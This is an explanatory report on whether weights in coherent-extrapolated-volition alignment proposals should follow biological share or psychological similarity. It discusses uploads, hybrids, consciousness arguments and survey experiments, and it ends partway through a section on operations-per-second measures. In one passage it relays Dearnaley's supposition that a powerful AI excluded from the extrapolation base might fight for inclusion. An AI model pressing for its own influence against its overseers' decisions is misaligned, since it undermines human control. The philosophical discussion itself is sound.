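# Biological share and psychological similarity as measures of how human a being is

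## Why would anyone measure how human a being is?

Biological share and psychological similarity are two ways to measure how human a being is. Biological share is the fraction of the being's thinking that runs on living tissue. Psychological similarity is how close its mind and values are to those of ordinary people. Either measure could matter to AI safety proposals in which a very powerful AI would act on what humanity would want after long reflection. Such a proposal must specify whose wishes count and how much. That looks easy for people with ordinary brains, but it is harder for someone who does part of her thinking on a chip, or for a copy of a human mind that runs on a computer. Nobody appears to have published a full formula for either measure, so the formulas and scores in this report are illustrations unless they are attributed to a named source.

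### What people would want if they knew more

The best-known proposal of this family is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which suggested that the first superintelligent AI should carry out the wishes people would have "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The extrapolated volition of a person or group is what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and understood themselves better.

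Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the same proposal, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. There is no orange juice, but there is lemonade. Someone who brings the lemonade has imagined what the friend would ask for if they knew what was in the refrigerator, and acted on that.

Yudkowsky wants the AI to do this for all of humanity, and to account for much more than missing facts. In one of the 2004 cases, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

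The word "coherent" means that the AI may act on the result only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Nearly everyone, on reflection, would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI prevents that. If people still disagree about pizza toppings after reflection, the AI does not intervene.

The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose volitions the AI extrapolates and combines. Yudkowsky would begin with the billions of people alive at the time, including the programmers, and the Arbital article gives each of them equal weight. The base includes very young children, uncontacted tribes and any cryonics patients whom doctors could still revive. It excludes other mammals and the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, one of the article's examples. The reasoning is partly political. "Everyone now alive" is a simple rule that people can agree on before anybody knows what the AI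 will conclude, and it includes everyone who could object to being left out.

A commenter under the article doubted that this line stands out so clearly. The commenter argued that one could just as well weight people by their current influence, count every human who has ever lived, or count every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. None of these alternatives involves grading beings by how human they are.

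### Beings the default does not place

All of this assumes that we can tell who the living humans are. A hybrid is a being whose cognition runs partly on biological tissue and partly on artificial hardware. A woman with a small memory implant is a hybrid, but she is surely still a living human. If surgeons then moved her mental functions onto hardware one by one until no biological neurons remained, she would have one full vote before the first operation and either one or none after the last. The phrase "all living humans" is too vague to determine which, or at which operation she would lose her vote if she did.

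An upload, a working copy of a particular human mind that runs on a computer, reaches the same point in one step. It remembers a human childhood and may want exactly what the original person wants, but it has no living cells.

People with altered minds pose the reverse problem. A person could have an ordinary body and brain but values that somebody else designed from scratch. Under the default, this person counts at full weight, because the only criteria are being human and being alive.

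How much this matters depends on when the base is fixed. A base fixed today would contain few hybrids and no uploads, so the default would work tolerably well. It would work less well if the AI started later or if the base stayed open to newcomers. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues that the base should stay open, so that the AI always acts on the volitions of all sentient beings existing at the time, including digital minds.

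A closed base also has a drawback. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, considers "posthumans", people so changed by technology that they may no longer count as human. Baum cites a poll in which most Americans opposed a range of enhancement technologies. If the AI consults only present-day humans and they would rather stay as they are, posthumans might never exist. Baum finds it ironic that some supporters of the proposal speak of giving a say only to humanity while hoping for a posthuman future.

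### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum argues more generally that "do what society wants" leaves three separate decisions implicit. Designers must decide who belongs to the group (standing), how to find out what each member values (measurement), and how to combine many sets of values into one (aggregation).

The method used to measure values can by itself change the result. Baum points to a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses. The annual rates ranged from minus 6 percent, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing, partly because the studies used different methods. An AI might therefore prepare for the distant future or ignore it, depending on which method it learned from. Nonhuman minds add to the problem because they may require different methods. A questionnaire can't reveal what a cow values,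 but designers might be able to read an artificial mind's values from its source code.

Aggregation, or combining individual views into a group decision, is the traditional subject of social choice theory, which has an active research programme in AI. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern and Micha, 2026) surveys work that uses the theory to find where current methods of combining human feedback fail. That work does not tell a designer whom to include. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) follows Baum in doubting that social choice theory can settle the deeper questions of standing, measurement and aggregation.

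A measure of humanness can belong to more than one part of Baum's division. If a being scores zero and therefore gets zero weight, it has no standing. If it scores 0.4 and gets four tenths of a vote, the measure is part of the aggregation rule. Psychological similarity also involves measurement, because nobody can compute it without first finding out what the being values. The being's values are then used twice, once as the opinion to be counted and once to decide how much that opinion counts. With biological share, they are used only as the opinion to be counted.

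In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) thinks designers cannot leave all this to the AI, because any process that decides who belongs must already have members. For example, women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum considers the problem circular because society's combined values cannot choose the procedure that determines what those values are.

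### Yudkowsky on partial inclusion

Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers have to start somewhere and tries to make the starting point matter less. The first procedure is only an "initial dynamic", which humanity's combined volition may rewrite. So the programmers begin with living humans and let the majority volition choose whether to admit chimpanzees on the next round. The Arbital article defends this order. If people would want animals in the base after thinking it over, they are added. If most people wouldn't, anyone who cares about animals has to spend some of their own influence on protecting them, which the article describes as fair to everyone else.

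Moret replies that nobody would accept this reasoning from a narrower group. If an AI extrapolated only the wishes of men, on the theory that men would include women if that turned out to be right, women would face a risk for no good reason. Moret thinks the risk is worse for other species and digital minds, because people care most about those who resemble them, and factory farming shows how far the neglect can go. Moret proposes including from the start every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, but allows that other considerations might outweigh the case for doing so.

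Regardless of that dispute, deferral works better for chimpanzees than for hybrids. Chimpanzees are clearly outside the first base, so its members can vote on them. It is unclear whether the woman with the replaced brain is outside it, so somebody has to decide whether she is a voter before any vote can take place.

Yudkowsky comes closest to a scale in a passage on infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease. Extrapolated strictly on their own terms, such minds might lack the moral and social complexity to want what others would call a rescue. An infant might develop into a strange "super-infant" and never into a human adult. Yudkowsky suggests that humankind might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require any mind outside the range to grow into it, much as a six-year-old would have to reach eighteen before choosing where to go next. This is a guess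 about what humanity might decide later, and the programmers would not write it in. The range is also a threshold that a mind either meets or doesn't, and nobody in the passage receives part of a vote.

Yudkowsky is much firmer about weighting people by merit. Asked whether the wise and kind should count for more, he says he strongly dislikes the idea because "it smacks of disenfranchisement". Even if humanity wanted such a rule, all its extrapolated volitions would still have to vote on what wisdom and kindness are. If the programmers supplied their own definitions, he writes, they would be taking over the world by proxy.

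That objection applies to any measure of humanness that programmers write themselves, though perhaps more strongly to psychological similarity than to biological share. If a measure is based on similar values, a person with unusual convictions could count for less because of them, which comes close to judging their character in a way that measuring tissue does not.

Unequal influence does appear in this literature, though. Baum observes that markets already combine people's values in a way that gives the rich more weight. The Arbital article includes a graded scheme as a safeguard in case most of humanity turns out to be selfish even on reflection. The AI would extrapolate the people who contributed to building it, weight them by the size of their contribution, and let them approve or reject, but not edit, the plan that came from everyone.

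Baum also examines the grading rule that many people would think of first, which gives animals a smaller vote because they are less cognitively sophisticated. The same rule would give humans a smaller vote than posthumans or superintelligent machines. Biological share and psychological similarity avoid that result because neither rises with ability. A mind far more capable than any human would probably score lower on similarity.

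### Writing the weights down

Write $s$ for substrate share, the fraction from 0 to 1 of a being's cognition that runs on biological tissue. Write $m$ for functional similarity, which runs from 0 to 1 and expresses how close the being's psychology and values are to those of baseline humans, the people, real or averaged, with whom one compares it. The weight $w$ is how much the being's extrapolated volition counts in the combined result. If $v_i(x)$ is how strongly being $i$ would favour outcome $x$ after extrapolation, with negative numbers for opposition, a simple combined result is

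$$V(x) = \sum_i w_i \, v_i(x)$$

and the AI prefers outcomes with a higher $V$. Under the default, $w_i = 1$ for every living human and $w_i = 0$ for everything else. The simplest alternatives set $w_i = s_i$ or $w_i = m_i$.

Yudkowsky's proposal was more complicated than this sum. He writes in the 2004 paper that coherence is "not a simple question of a majority vote". A weak and confused preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 percent. The sum can imitate that much if $v_i$ measures strength of preference and there is a common scale for comparing strength between people. Baum warns that such a scale is hard to find, since some people hold values they refuse to trade against anything.

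The formula leaves out other features of Yudkowsky's proposal. He wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, although he says later in the same paper that the first procedure might not include this rule. He also wanted it to extrapolate people growing up together and influencing one another, so their volitions are not independent numbers that can simply be added. He was unsure whether the finished process would contain anything recognisable as individual votes. The weighted sum is therefore a simplification, but it is good enough to show what a change in $w$ does.

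### Six test beings

Six beings, some real and some imaginary, show that the two measures can differ. The scores below are rough illustrations, not measurements. The last column is an interpretation of what the default would do.

| Being | $s$ | $m$ | Weight under the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified adult | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Hybrid with a cognitive implant | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Faithful upload | 0 | 0.95 | Unclear |
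| Dish of human neurons | 1 | Near 0 | 0 |
| Fully biological human with engineered values | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Language model trained on human text | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The unmodified adult scores below 1 on similarity because hardly anyone matches an average exactly. The hybrid's implant does a fifth of her thinking and has changed her outlook only a little. The upload has the same similarity score as the person it copies.

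The dish is a layer of cultured human brain cells on a chip. It gets the maximum substrate score because $s$ is the fraction of processing done in living tissue, not the amount, and all of the cells' processing happens in living tissue. A few thousand neurons therefore score as high as a whole brain.

The human with engineered values scores 0.5 because they have ordinary perception, memory and emotion but use them to pursue aims that few other people share. The language model's 0.4 is the least certain number in the table. Someone who compares only the model's writing with people's might put it far higher, while someone who compares their inner workings might put it near zero.

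The choice of weights can change the AI's decision. Suppose the adult, the hybrid and the upload are the entire base, and a plan gets $v = -0.5$ from the adult, $-0.2$ from the hybrid and $+0.9$ from the upload. With equal weights the total is $+0.2$ and the plan goes ahead. With $w = m$ the total is again about $+0.2$, because all three score almost the same on similarity. With $w = s$ and the same values of $v$, the upload has zero weight, so the total falls to $-0.66$ and the AI rejects the plan.

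## What are the arguments for counting tissue and for counting similarity?

In the last example, the upload's strong support for the plan counted for nothing because the upload had no living cells, so the AI rejected the plan. A designer who sets the weights that way needs a reason to think cells matter. Consciousness might depend on living tissue, tissue might be harder to fake than behaviour, or the drives that evolution gave living things might entitle them to a say.

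### Consciousness and living tissue

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) makes the case for counting tissue in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Seth uses "biological naturalism" to mean the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. This is separate from intelligence, which concerns what a system can do.

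Seth argues mainly against computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. Software can move from one computer to another because engineers designed it to be separable from the hardware, and Seth doubts that brains have any such division. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by diffusing freely through cell membranes, so a silicon substitute for a neuron would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to stop damaging chemicals building up inside them, which makes the firing both a signal and a form of upkeep. Seth adds that simulating something usually doesn't produce it, as when a computer simulates a storm without getting wet. A simulated brain is guaranteed to be conscious only if consciousness is a computation, which is the claim in dispute.

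The positive case for counting tissue is that experience may grow out of the body's work of staying alive. According to a theory called predictive processing, the brain perceives by guessing what caused its sensory signals and then correcting the guesses. Some of these guesses are about the body's own condition and mainly help keep it alive. Seth thinks emotions and moods may depend on them. Every cell also maintains itself by constantly rebuilding its own material and boundary. Computers don't make themselves in this way, so if experience does depend on staying alive, they lack what it depends on.

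Seth does not claim to have disproved functionalism, and he allows that life need not be carbon-based. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains, he also distinguishes functionalism, which is about what is sufficient for consciousness, from biological naturalism, which is about what is necessary. If computation is not sufficient, that alone very likely rules out conscious digital AI, even if living tissue isn't necessary.

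Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, objects that most of the properties Seth examines may not be unique to living things. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material and questions whether anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) reports that scientists broadly agree that current AI systems are not conscious, but agree much less about why. Because of this disagreement, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) combine 13 perspectives on consciousness in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*. Being made of biological neurons is strong evidence of consciousness on some theories and nearly irrelevant on others.

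Even if Seth is right, substrate share is an awkward way to apply his idea. The idea sets a necessary condition, which a being either meets or fails, but $s$ is a fraction. His argument doesn't imply that a woman who does a fifth of her thinking on an implant is only four fifths conscious. It is also about organisms that regulate their own bodies, but the dish of neurons has the maximum $s$ and no body to regulate.

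The philosopher Ned Block's "meat hypothesis" suggests that consciousness may depend on the biological mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations, as well as on the computations themselves. *From cacophony to hierarchy* reports that Block sees a tension between stressing the mechanisms, which helps the case for consciousness in simple animals, and stressing the computations, which helps the case for it in AI. Like the preceding argument, the hypothesis could justify requiring some living tissue before a being gets any weight, but it doesn't justify a weight that rises in proportion to the tissue. A snail, for example, does all its thinking on living tissue.

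### Faking the signs of a mind

One half of the argument about fakery has better support than the other. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that if we met aliens who communicated and cooperated in complicated ways, we should assume they were conscious, because otherwise humans would be inexplicably lucky to be conscious when the aliens were not. They withdraw this assumption for machines designed to mimic the superficial signs of consciousness, which include many present and near-future robots. A language model is an obvious candidate, because people have written a great deal about their feelings, and a system trained on that text can produce more of the same whether or not it feels anything.

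So behaviour can mislead, but it doesn't follow that tissue is hard to fake, and Schwitzgebel and Pober don't argue that it is. The idea is somewhat plausible, since an inspector with a scanner can confirm that a skull contains neurons without trusting what their owner says, but measuring $s$ takes much more than detecting neurons. Mimicry is mainly a problem for measures of similarity that rely on outward behaviour. A measure that compared inner workings would be less exposed to it, so the argument from mimicry bears more on how to measure $m$ than on whether to replace it with $s$.

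### Evolved drives

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, bases moral claims on where a being's drives came from. Dearnaley observes in *2.5. Evolution and Ethics* that chemistry has no goals but organisms behave as though they do. Evolution explains this, because organisms that seek food and safety leave more descendants. But a constructed agent gets its purpose from whoever made it. If the makers were competent, it will want what they want and care about its own welfare only as a means of helping them. Dearnaley concludes that such an agent would not want moral standing and that we shouldn't give it any.

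*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) makes a related argument that an organism's drives are inherent, while an AI's goals are imposed from outside. One objection is that training also "grows" goals inside an AI. The paper replies that training adjusts numbers on fixed hardware to meet somebody else's target, whereas an embryo builds its own body. That difference is real, but it is unclear why it should decide who has a claim. A newborn had no more control over the natural selection that shaped its drives than a neural network has over its training target.

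Dearnaley's version is more useful for voting because it draws attention to the maker, who already has a vote. If a company built a million agents that wanted whatever its owner wanted, giving each of them a vote would in effect give the owner a million extra votes.

In 2023 Dearnaley proposed a criterion for moral worth that combines elements of both metrics. An intelligent agent qualifies if it is, or primarily is, a member of a sapient species whose drives came from natural selection. A species is sapient, roughly, if it can pass on far more information through culture than through genes. A very accurate and functionally equivalent emulation of such an agent also qualifies. Its worth may vary if someone has significantly modified its drives or capabilities, though Dearnaley left the details for later.

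The word "primarily" resembles a cut-off for biological share, although Dearnaley gives no number and does not restrict it to cognition. The provisions for emulations and modified drives are closer to functional similarity. Of the six test beings, the unmodified adult and the hybrid would qualify, as would the upload if it were accurate enough and the human with engineered values, though perhaps with reduced worth for the latter. The dish would not qualify because it is not an intelligent agent, nor would the language model, because it is not an accurate emulation of any particular person.

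This is a weak argument for tissue, because the upload has evolved drives but no cells, and the engineered human has designed drives despite being entirely biological. A designer who cares about evolved drives should therefore ask about a being's origins. Substrate share is a good proxy for origins only while nearly all living brains have ordinary human drives and nearly all hardware has designed ones.

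The criterion also has a political side. Dearnaley expects that an excluded sapient species would eventually fight for inclusion, probably with weapons of mass destruction. A powerful AI might do the same. Dearnaley still excludes AI because a well-designed one would not want to be included, and the series is openly based on the assumption that people will have learned to build AI that way.

### Equal status for equal minds

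Bostrom and Shulman's Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, from *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), conflicts with counting tissue. It holds that the material a being runs on makes no difference to its moral status, so two beings that work alike and feel alike count equally even if one is made of cells and the other of silicon.

If the faithful upload has the same functions and experiences as the person it copies, it has the same moral status. But $w = s$ gives the person a full vote and the upload none.

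Under a companion principle, two beings with the same functions and experiences have equal status even if one was born and the other built. Dearnaley can accept the first principle for accurate emulations, but the second is hard to reconcile with giving evolution a special role.

Bostrom and Shulman propose both principles tentatively and list possible exceptions. On some theories, relationships raise a being's status, which is one explanation for why babies and pets matter more than their mental capacities alone would suggest. On other theories, what a being could easily have been also matters. Shelly Kagan, for instance, gives a severely disabled human a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because a very similar process would have produced a human with typical abilities.

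Because of the condition about experience, Seth could accept the principle and still deny that it ever applies to a digital upload, which he thinks probably has no experiences to compare. Bostrom and Shulman think a sufficiently accurate brain emulation would be conscious, but the principle doesn't establish that.

The principle also gives no direct support to $w = m$, because it compares only beings that match completely and leaves open how much status, if any, a being loses as it becomes less like a human. Bostrom and Shulman think that AIs built very differently from brains could be conscious and that some digital minds might have stronger moral claims than people do, so they would have little reason to assign a mind lower status for being unlike ours.

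### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

To apply the principle to an upload, we must show that a change of material does not alter experience. The best-known attempt is Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers argues that any two systems have the same kind of experience if they share the same functional organisation, in enough detail to determine how they would behave. In his "fading qualia" argument, he assumes the opposite and tries to show that the results are hard to believe.

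1. Suppose that a silicon system, Robot, has the same organisation as a conscious person but no experience at all.
2. The person could then be turned into Robot in tiny steps. Each step replaces a neuron with a chip that does exactly the same job, so the organisation and behaviour never change.
3. Since the person is conscious and Robot isn't, experience must either vanish at a single step or fade over many.
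4. Vanishing is implausible. One neuron would make the difference between vivid experience and none, and known laws of nature contain no sudden breaks of that kind.
5. Fading is implausible too, because it would leave someone conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything they were experiencing.

Chalmers illustrates the fifth step with Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. Joe behaves exactly as he did before, so he says that the uniforms are bright red and yellow and complains about the noise. If his experience has faded, he actually sees a tepid pink and hears a distant rumble. Chalmers finds it more believable that Joe's experience has not changed, in which case Robot is conscious after all.

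The philosopher John Searle imagined the process differently. In his version, the patient realises with horror that she is going blind and hears her own voice say that she sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could produce this horror, because the remaining neurons and the chips are doing what they always did. Some patients with brain damage do deny that they are blind, but Chalmers answers that, unlike Joe, they have impaired reasoning.

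If the argument works, it shows that the copy has some experience. The principle of non-discrimination requires the copy to have the same experience as the original, so Chalmers adds a second case. Surgeons install a silicon duplicate of one small brain circuit and a switch between it and the original. If the silicon circuit made red things look blue, flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple appear to change colour repeatedly, yet the person looking at it would notice nothing, even while paying attention. Chalmers considers this even less plausible than Joe's mistake, though he presents both cases as reasons for belief, not proofs.

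Block objects that Chalmers relies too heavily on what Joe notices. If consciousness depends on tissue, the chips could disrupt Joe's access to his own experience without changing anything he says. Calling his introspection healthy because its functional organisation is unchanged would beg the question.

In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) looks for an alternative to experience either vanishing or fading. If admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle gradually replaced the bronze with gold and kept the shape the same, it would at some point be indeterminate whether the statue was still a bronze, but it would never become a bronze of anybody else. Similarly, if an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, it could become indeterminate whether Joe had a brain, and therefore whether he had his original experience, without his ever having a paler one.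 He would then never be both definitely conscious and badly mistaken about his experience.

Mogensen's answer requires consciousness to have borderline cases, which Chalmers and many other philosophers doubt. It also requires experience to come from the brain's activity as a whole. Otherwise, replacing only the visual neurons could make a patient blind without the patient noticing. If both assumptions hold, "Joe is conscious" becomes less true as more of his brain is replaced. This is about as close as the debate comes to a reason for fractional weights, though Mogensen doesn't use it that way, and the degree of truth might not fall at the same rate as $s$.

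For anyone setting weights, the most damaging objection is to the second step. Peter Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and Block argue that no chip could do exactly what a neuron does. A neuron's behaviour depends on the lengths of its fibres, blood flow, nearby support cells and tens of thousands of ion channels in its membrane, and probably only another biological neuron could reproduce all of it.

Chalmers anticipated a similar objection and replies that if silicon can't duplicate a brain's organisation, there are no silicon duplicates and his claim about duplicates is unaffected. That is correct, but it makes the claim much less useful here, because real uploads would be approximations and his argument doesn't establish how good an approximation has to be.

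### An argument from aliens

Pober and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, agree that neuron replacement fails for this reason, but still think consciousness can exist in very different materials. They defend this view with three premises about life elsewhere.

The first claim is that at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species exist at some time in the observable universe, or one for every billion galaxies. These are species capable of complex communication, cooperation and pursuit of goals. In a survey cited in support, the median scientific estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy.

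The second premise is that these species are made of substantially different materials. Life on Earth builds its proteins from a standard set of twenty amino acids, but researchers have found thousands of other sets that might work about as well. Life in sulphuric acid might use silicon in many of its molecules, although still on a carbon frame.

The third premise is that some of the species with different chemistry are conscious. It rests on the same reasoning about luck as the paper's earlier argument. If only 2 percent of sophisticated species were conscious, humans would be strikingly lucky to be among them. If 20 percent were, there would be at least 200 conscious species, and it would be odd if they all shared our chemistry.

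The argument depends on untested estimates about life that nobody has observed, but it does not require a perfect artificial neuron. It counts against the idea that consciousness requires human tissue. Its relevance to computer chips is much less clear, and Pober and Schwitzgebel, who make the argument together, disagree about it. Pober would assume that chips cannot support consciousness until there is some reason to think they can, while Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to draw the line between chips and everything else. Either way, the argument gives little support to $m$, because its conscious aliens might be nothing like us.

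### From consciousness to a vote

Even if we knew which beings were conscious, we still wouldn't know how to weight them. Shiller and colleagues find that the evidence strongly favours consciousness in chickens. A chicken gets no vote under Yudkowsky's default but would have a place in the base under Moret's proposal, so the two differ about what consciousness entitles a being to. Yudkowsky's base also includes cryonics patients who might be revived, though they are not conscious now.

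Weighting beings by their amount of experience would have strange results. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same mind contain twice as much experience as one, and that running a mind faster gives it more subjective time. If votes were weighted by experience, an upload running at ten times human speed would get ten votes while everyone else got one. Few people would accept that result, and neither $s$ nor $m$ would produce it.

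Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a society might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies even if each copy had the same moral status as anyone else, because otherwise people would have an incentive to make more of them. They write that once somebody can manufacture minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either regulate the manufacture or give up one person, one vote. These are reasons to give beings of equal moral status unequal political weight, and they depend on how the minds came about and how many there are.

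### Should weight follow values?

A defender of similarity could make the case without discussing consciousness. The AI in Yudkowsky's proposal extrapolates what people want, so a being contributes its values to the result, and the material that holds them is incidental. On this view, it makes sense to base a being's weight on its values.

The first part is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow. An election also collects opinions, and nobody thinks a ballot should count for more if it agrees with most of the others. For example, six people with $m = 0.95$ might mildly favour a plan, at $v = +0.5$ each, while four people with unusual values have $m = 0.5$ and strongly oppose it, at $v = -1$ each. With equal weights the total is $3 - 4 = -1$, and the AI rejects the plan. With $w = m$ it is $2.85 - 2 = +0.85$, and the plan goes ahead. The four lose because their values are unusual, even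 though their opposition is the kind of information the AI was supposed to collect.

The argument is more convincing for other parts of psychology. Extrapolation assumes a mind that can learn, reflect and feel something like regret, and Yudkowsky worried that extrapolating an infant might turn it into something strange. If a mind works very differently from ours, extrapolation might produce a result that does not represent it, which would be a reason to be cautious about the result or to use another method. That reason concerns how a being thinks, but a score that includes its values would also penalise it for what it wants.

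### What people think of humanlike robots

A designer might look to public opinion instead. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) ran six experiments with online participants on how people react to robots that look and act exactly like humans. In most of them, one group saw a picture of a person, and another saw a similar or identical picture and was told it showed an advanced robot.

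The table gives the main results. Scores run from 0 to 10, except in the sixth experiment, where they run to 100. The effect size $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | Pictured human labelled as human or robot | Comfort 7.01 against 5.67 ($d = 0.54$) |
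| 2 | 301 | Pharmacy worker labelled as human or robot | Comfort 9.11 against 5.35 ($d = 1.52$) |
| 3 | 201 | Shop worker described as human or as an indistinguishable robot | Service rating 6.83 against 5.27 ($d = 0.69$) |
| 4 | 200 | Video arguing that robots can or cannot have minds | Comfort in a shop with robot staff 5.11 against 3.88 |
| 5 | 610 | Worker described as human or robot | Service rating 6.44 against 5.67 ($d = 0.30$) |
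| 6 | 519 | Ordinary robots or robots sent to die in radioactive mines | Moral concern 51.14 against 35.32 ($d = 0.57$) |

The largest gaps between the human and the robot were in beliefs about their minds. In the second experiment, participants rated the human 8.60 on average for having consciousness and a soul, and the robot 1.68 ($d = 2.95$). In the third, people who saw the worker as less of a living organism also tended to credit it with less consciousness, empathy and ability to experience meaning. The researchers conclude that ideas about biology cause the difference. That is plausible, but they measured those ideas without varying them, so they have shown only a correlation.

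The fifth experiment added a group who rated the worker believing it was human, then learned it was a robot and rated it again. Their second ratings were about as low as those of people who had known from the start. However, the 35 percent of participants who scored lowest on a questionnaire about prejudice against robots rated the robot and the human about equally when they knew from the start which one they were rating.

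De Freitas and colleagues interpret the results as a bias in favour of our own species. Most of the experiments don't establish this, because someone who had read Seth could also conclude, from a theory that might be correct, that a robot with perfect manners probably isn't conscious. The sixth experiment is better evidence of bias. Participants all watched the same robot, described as physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. Those who learned that such robots die in mines thought it less able to understand harm than those given the ordinary description did ($d = 0.25$), although the robots' job has no bearing on what they can understand. A third group, who read that the robots eventually wear out and die, gave ratings close to those of the ordinary-description group, so the mention of death does not explain the drop.

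The researchers registered their plans in advance for only the last two of the six experiments, and the gap in service ratings was less than half as large in the fifth as in the third. They didn't ask in any of the six whether a robot should have a vote. The results suggest that many people would find it natural to count tissue, which could make $s$ easier to defend in public. They can't show that tissue deserves to count, and the sixth experiment gives some reason to distrust these intuitions when people benefit from using the robots. De Freitas and colleagues left out people with implants, and they ask whether closer integration with technology might make the line between humans and robots seem less absolute.

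## How could the biological share of a mind be measured?

A designer who wanted to count tissue would first have to choose a unit. Substrate share compares the amount of thinking that happens in living tissue, $B$, with the amount that happens on artificial hardware, $A$:

$$s = \frac{B}{B + A}$$

To calculate the biological share of a mind, one has to measure its biological and non-biological parts in the same unit, but thinking has no standard unit. One could compare the number of components, operations per second, energy use or stored information, or try to work out how much each part contributes to what the being does.

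A hypothetical woman has an ordinary brain and a large cognitive implant with invented specifications. The implant has 10 billion artificial units, performs $10^{14}$ operations per second, uses 50 watts and stores $10^{15}$ bytes, or a million gigabytes.

| Unit | Brain | Implant | Brain's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons or artificial units | 86 billion | 10 billion | 0.90 |
| Operations per second | $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ | $10^{14}$ | 0.09 to 0.999 |
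| Power | 20 watts | 50 watts | 0.29 |
| Stored information | $10^{15}$ to $7.5 \times 10^{18}$ bytes | $10^{15}$ bytes | 0.50 to 0.9999 |

Her brain does between a tenth and nearly all of her thinking, depending on the row. If $w = s$, her vote would vary just as much.

### Neurons and artificial units

Counting neurons is the simplest method. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the figure of 86 billion neurons. The study that produced this figure also found about 85 billion other cells in the brain. Neuroscientists traditionally thought that these cells mostly kept the neurons working, but some may also process information. Including them raises the woman's share from 0.90 to 0.94.

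A bigger problem is that an artificial unit may do much less than a neuron. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of simulating a neuron. The simplest treats it as a leaky store of charge that fires at a threshold, and needs 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond. A model that tracks the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell membrane needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand. If it took a hundred of the implant's units to do the work of one neuron, the brain would count as 8,600 billion units and its share would be 0.999.

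A count also measures capacity, not use. It includes units that stay switched off all day, and a neuron that fires constantly counts the same as one that hardly ever fires.

Some ethicists have considered neuron counts for a different purpose, comparing the moral importance of animals and people. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) discusses them as a possible "axiological weight", meaning how much one being adds to the size of a population when someone judges how good a world is. Humans have about 2,875 times as many cortical neurons as mice, so a mouse would count as about 0.00035 of a human.

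Tarsney and Thomas raise this idea as an objection to their own argument, which relies on past animals vastly outnumbering living people. They reply that past animals would still outweigh living people. If mice represent all other mammals, weighting by cortical neurons and lifespan reduces an estimated $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ past mammals to the equivalent of $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ humans, over three thousand times the present population. They also object that such weights conflict with equal consideration, and that it is hard to think of a plausible principle that discounts animals without discounting some humans.

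Substrate share avoids this last objection for people without hardware, since a fully biological person scores 1 whatever the size of their brain. But the objection still applies to hybrids. Neuron numbers vary by roughly 10 to 50 percent within a species, according to research that Carlsmith cites. A woman with 70 billion neurons and the same implant would score 0.875 instead of 0.896, so her vote would count slightly less because her brain was smaller.

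Rethink Priorities' *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* finds no straightforward evidence that differences in neuron counts reliably predict the capacities that matter for welfare. It recommends combining neuron counts with other measures rather than dismissing them entirely. The full report it summarises, Shriver's *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, lists some advantages of neuron counts, including that scientists can measure them in principle and that they correlate to some extent with relevant cognitive abilities. That correlation comes from comparing animals, and there is no reason to expect it to extend to artificial units, which engineers can make as simple as they like.

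### Operations per second

Counting operations comes closer to measuring work. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. An engineer could look up the implant's figure in its specifications. A brain doesn't do arithmetic this way, so somebody has to translate what it does into FLOPs.

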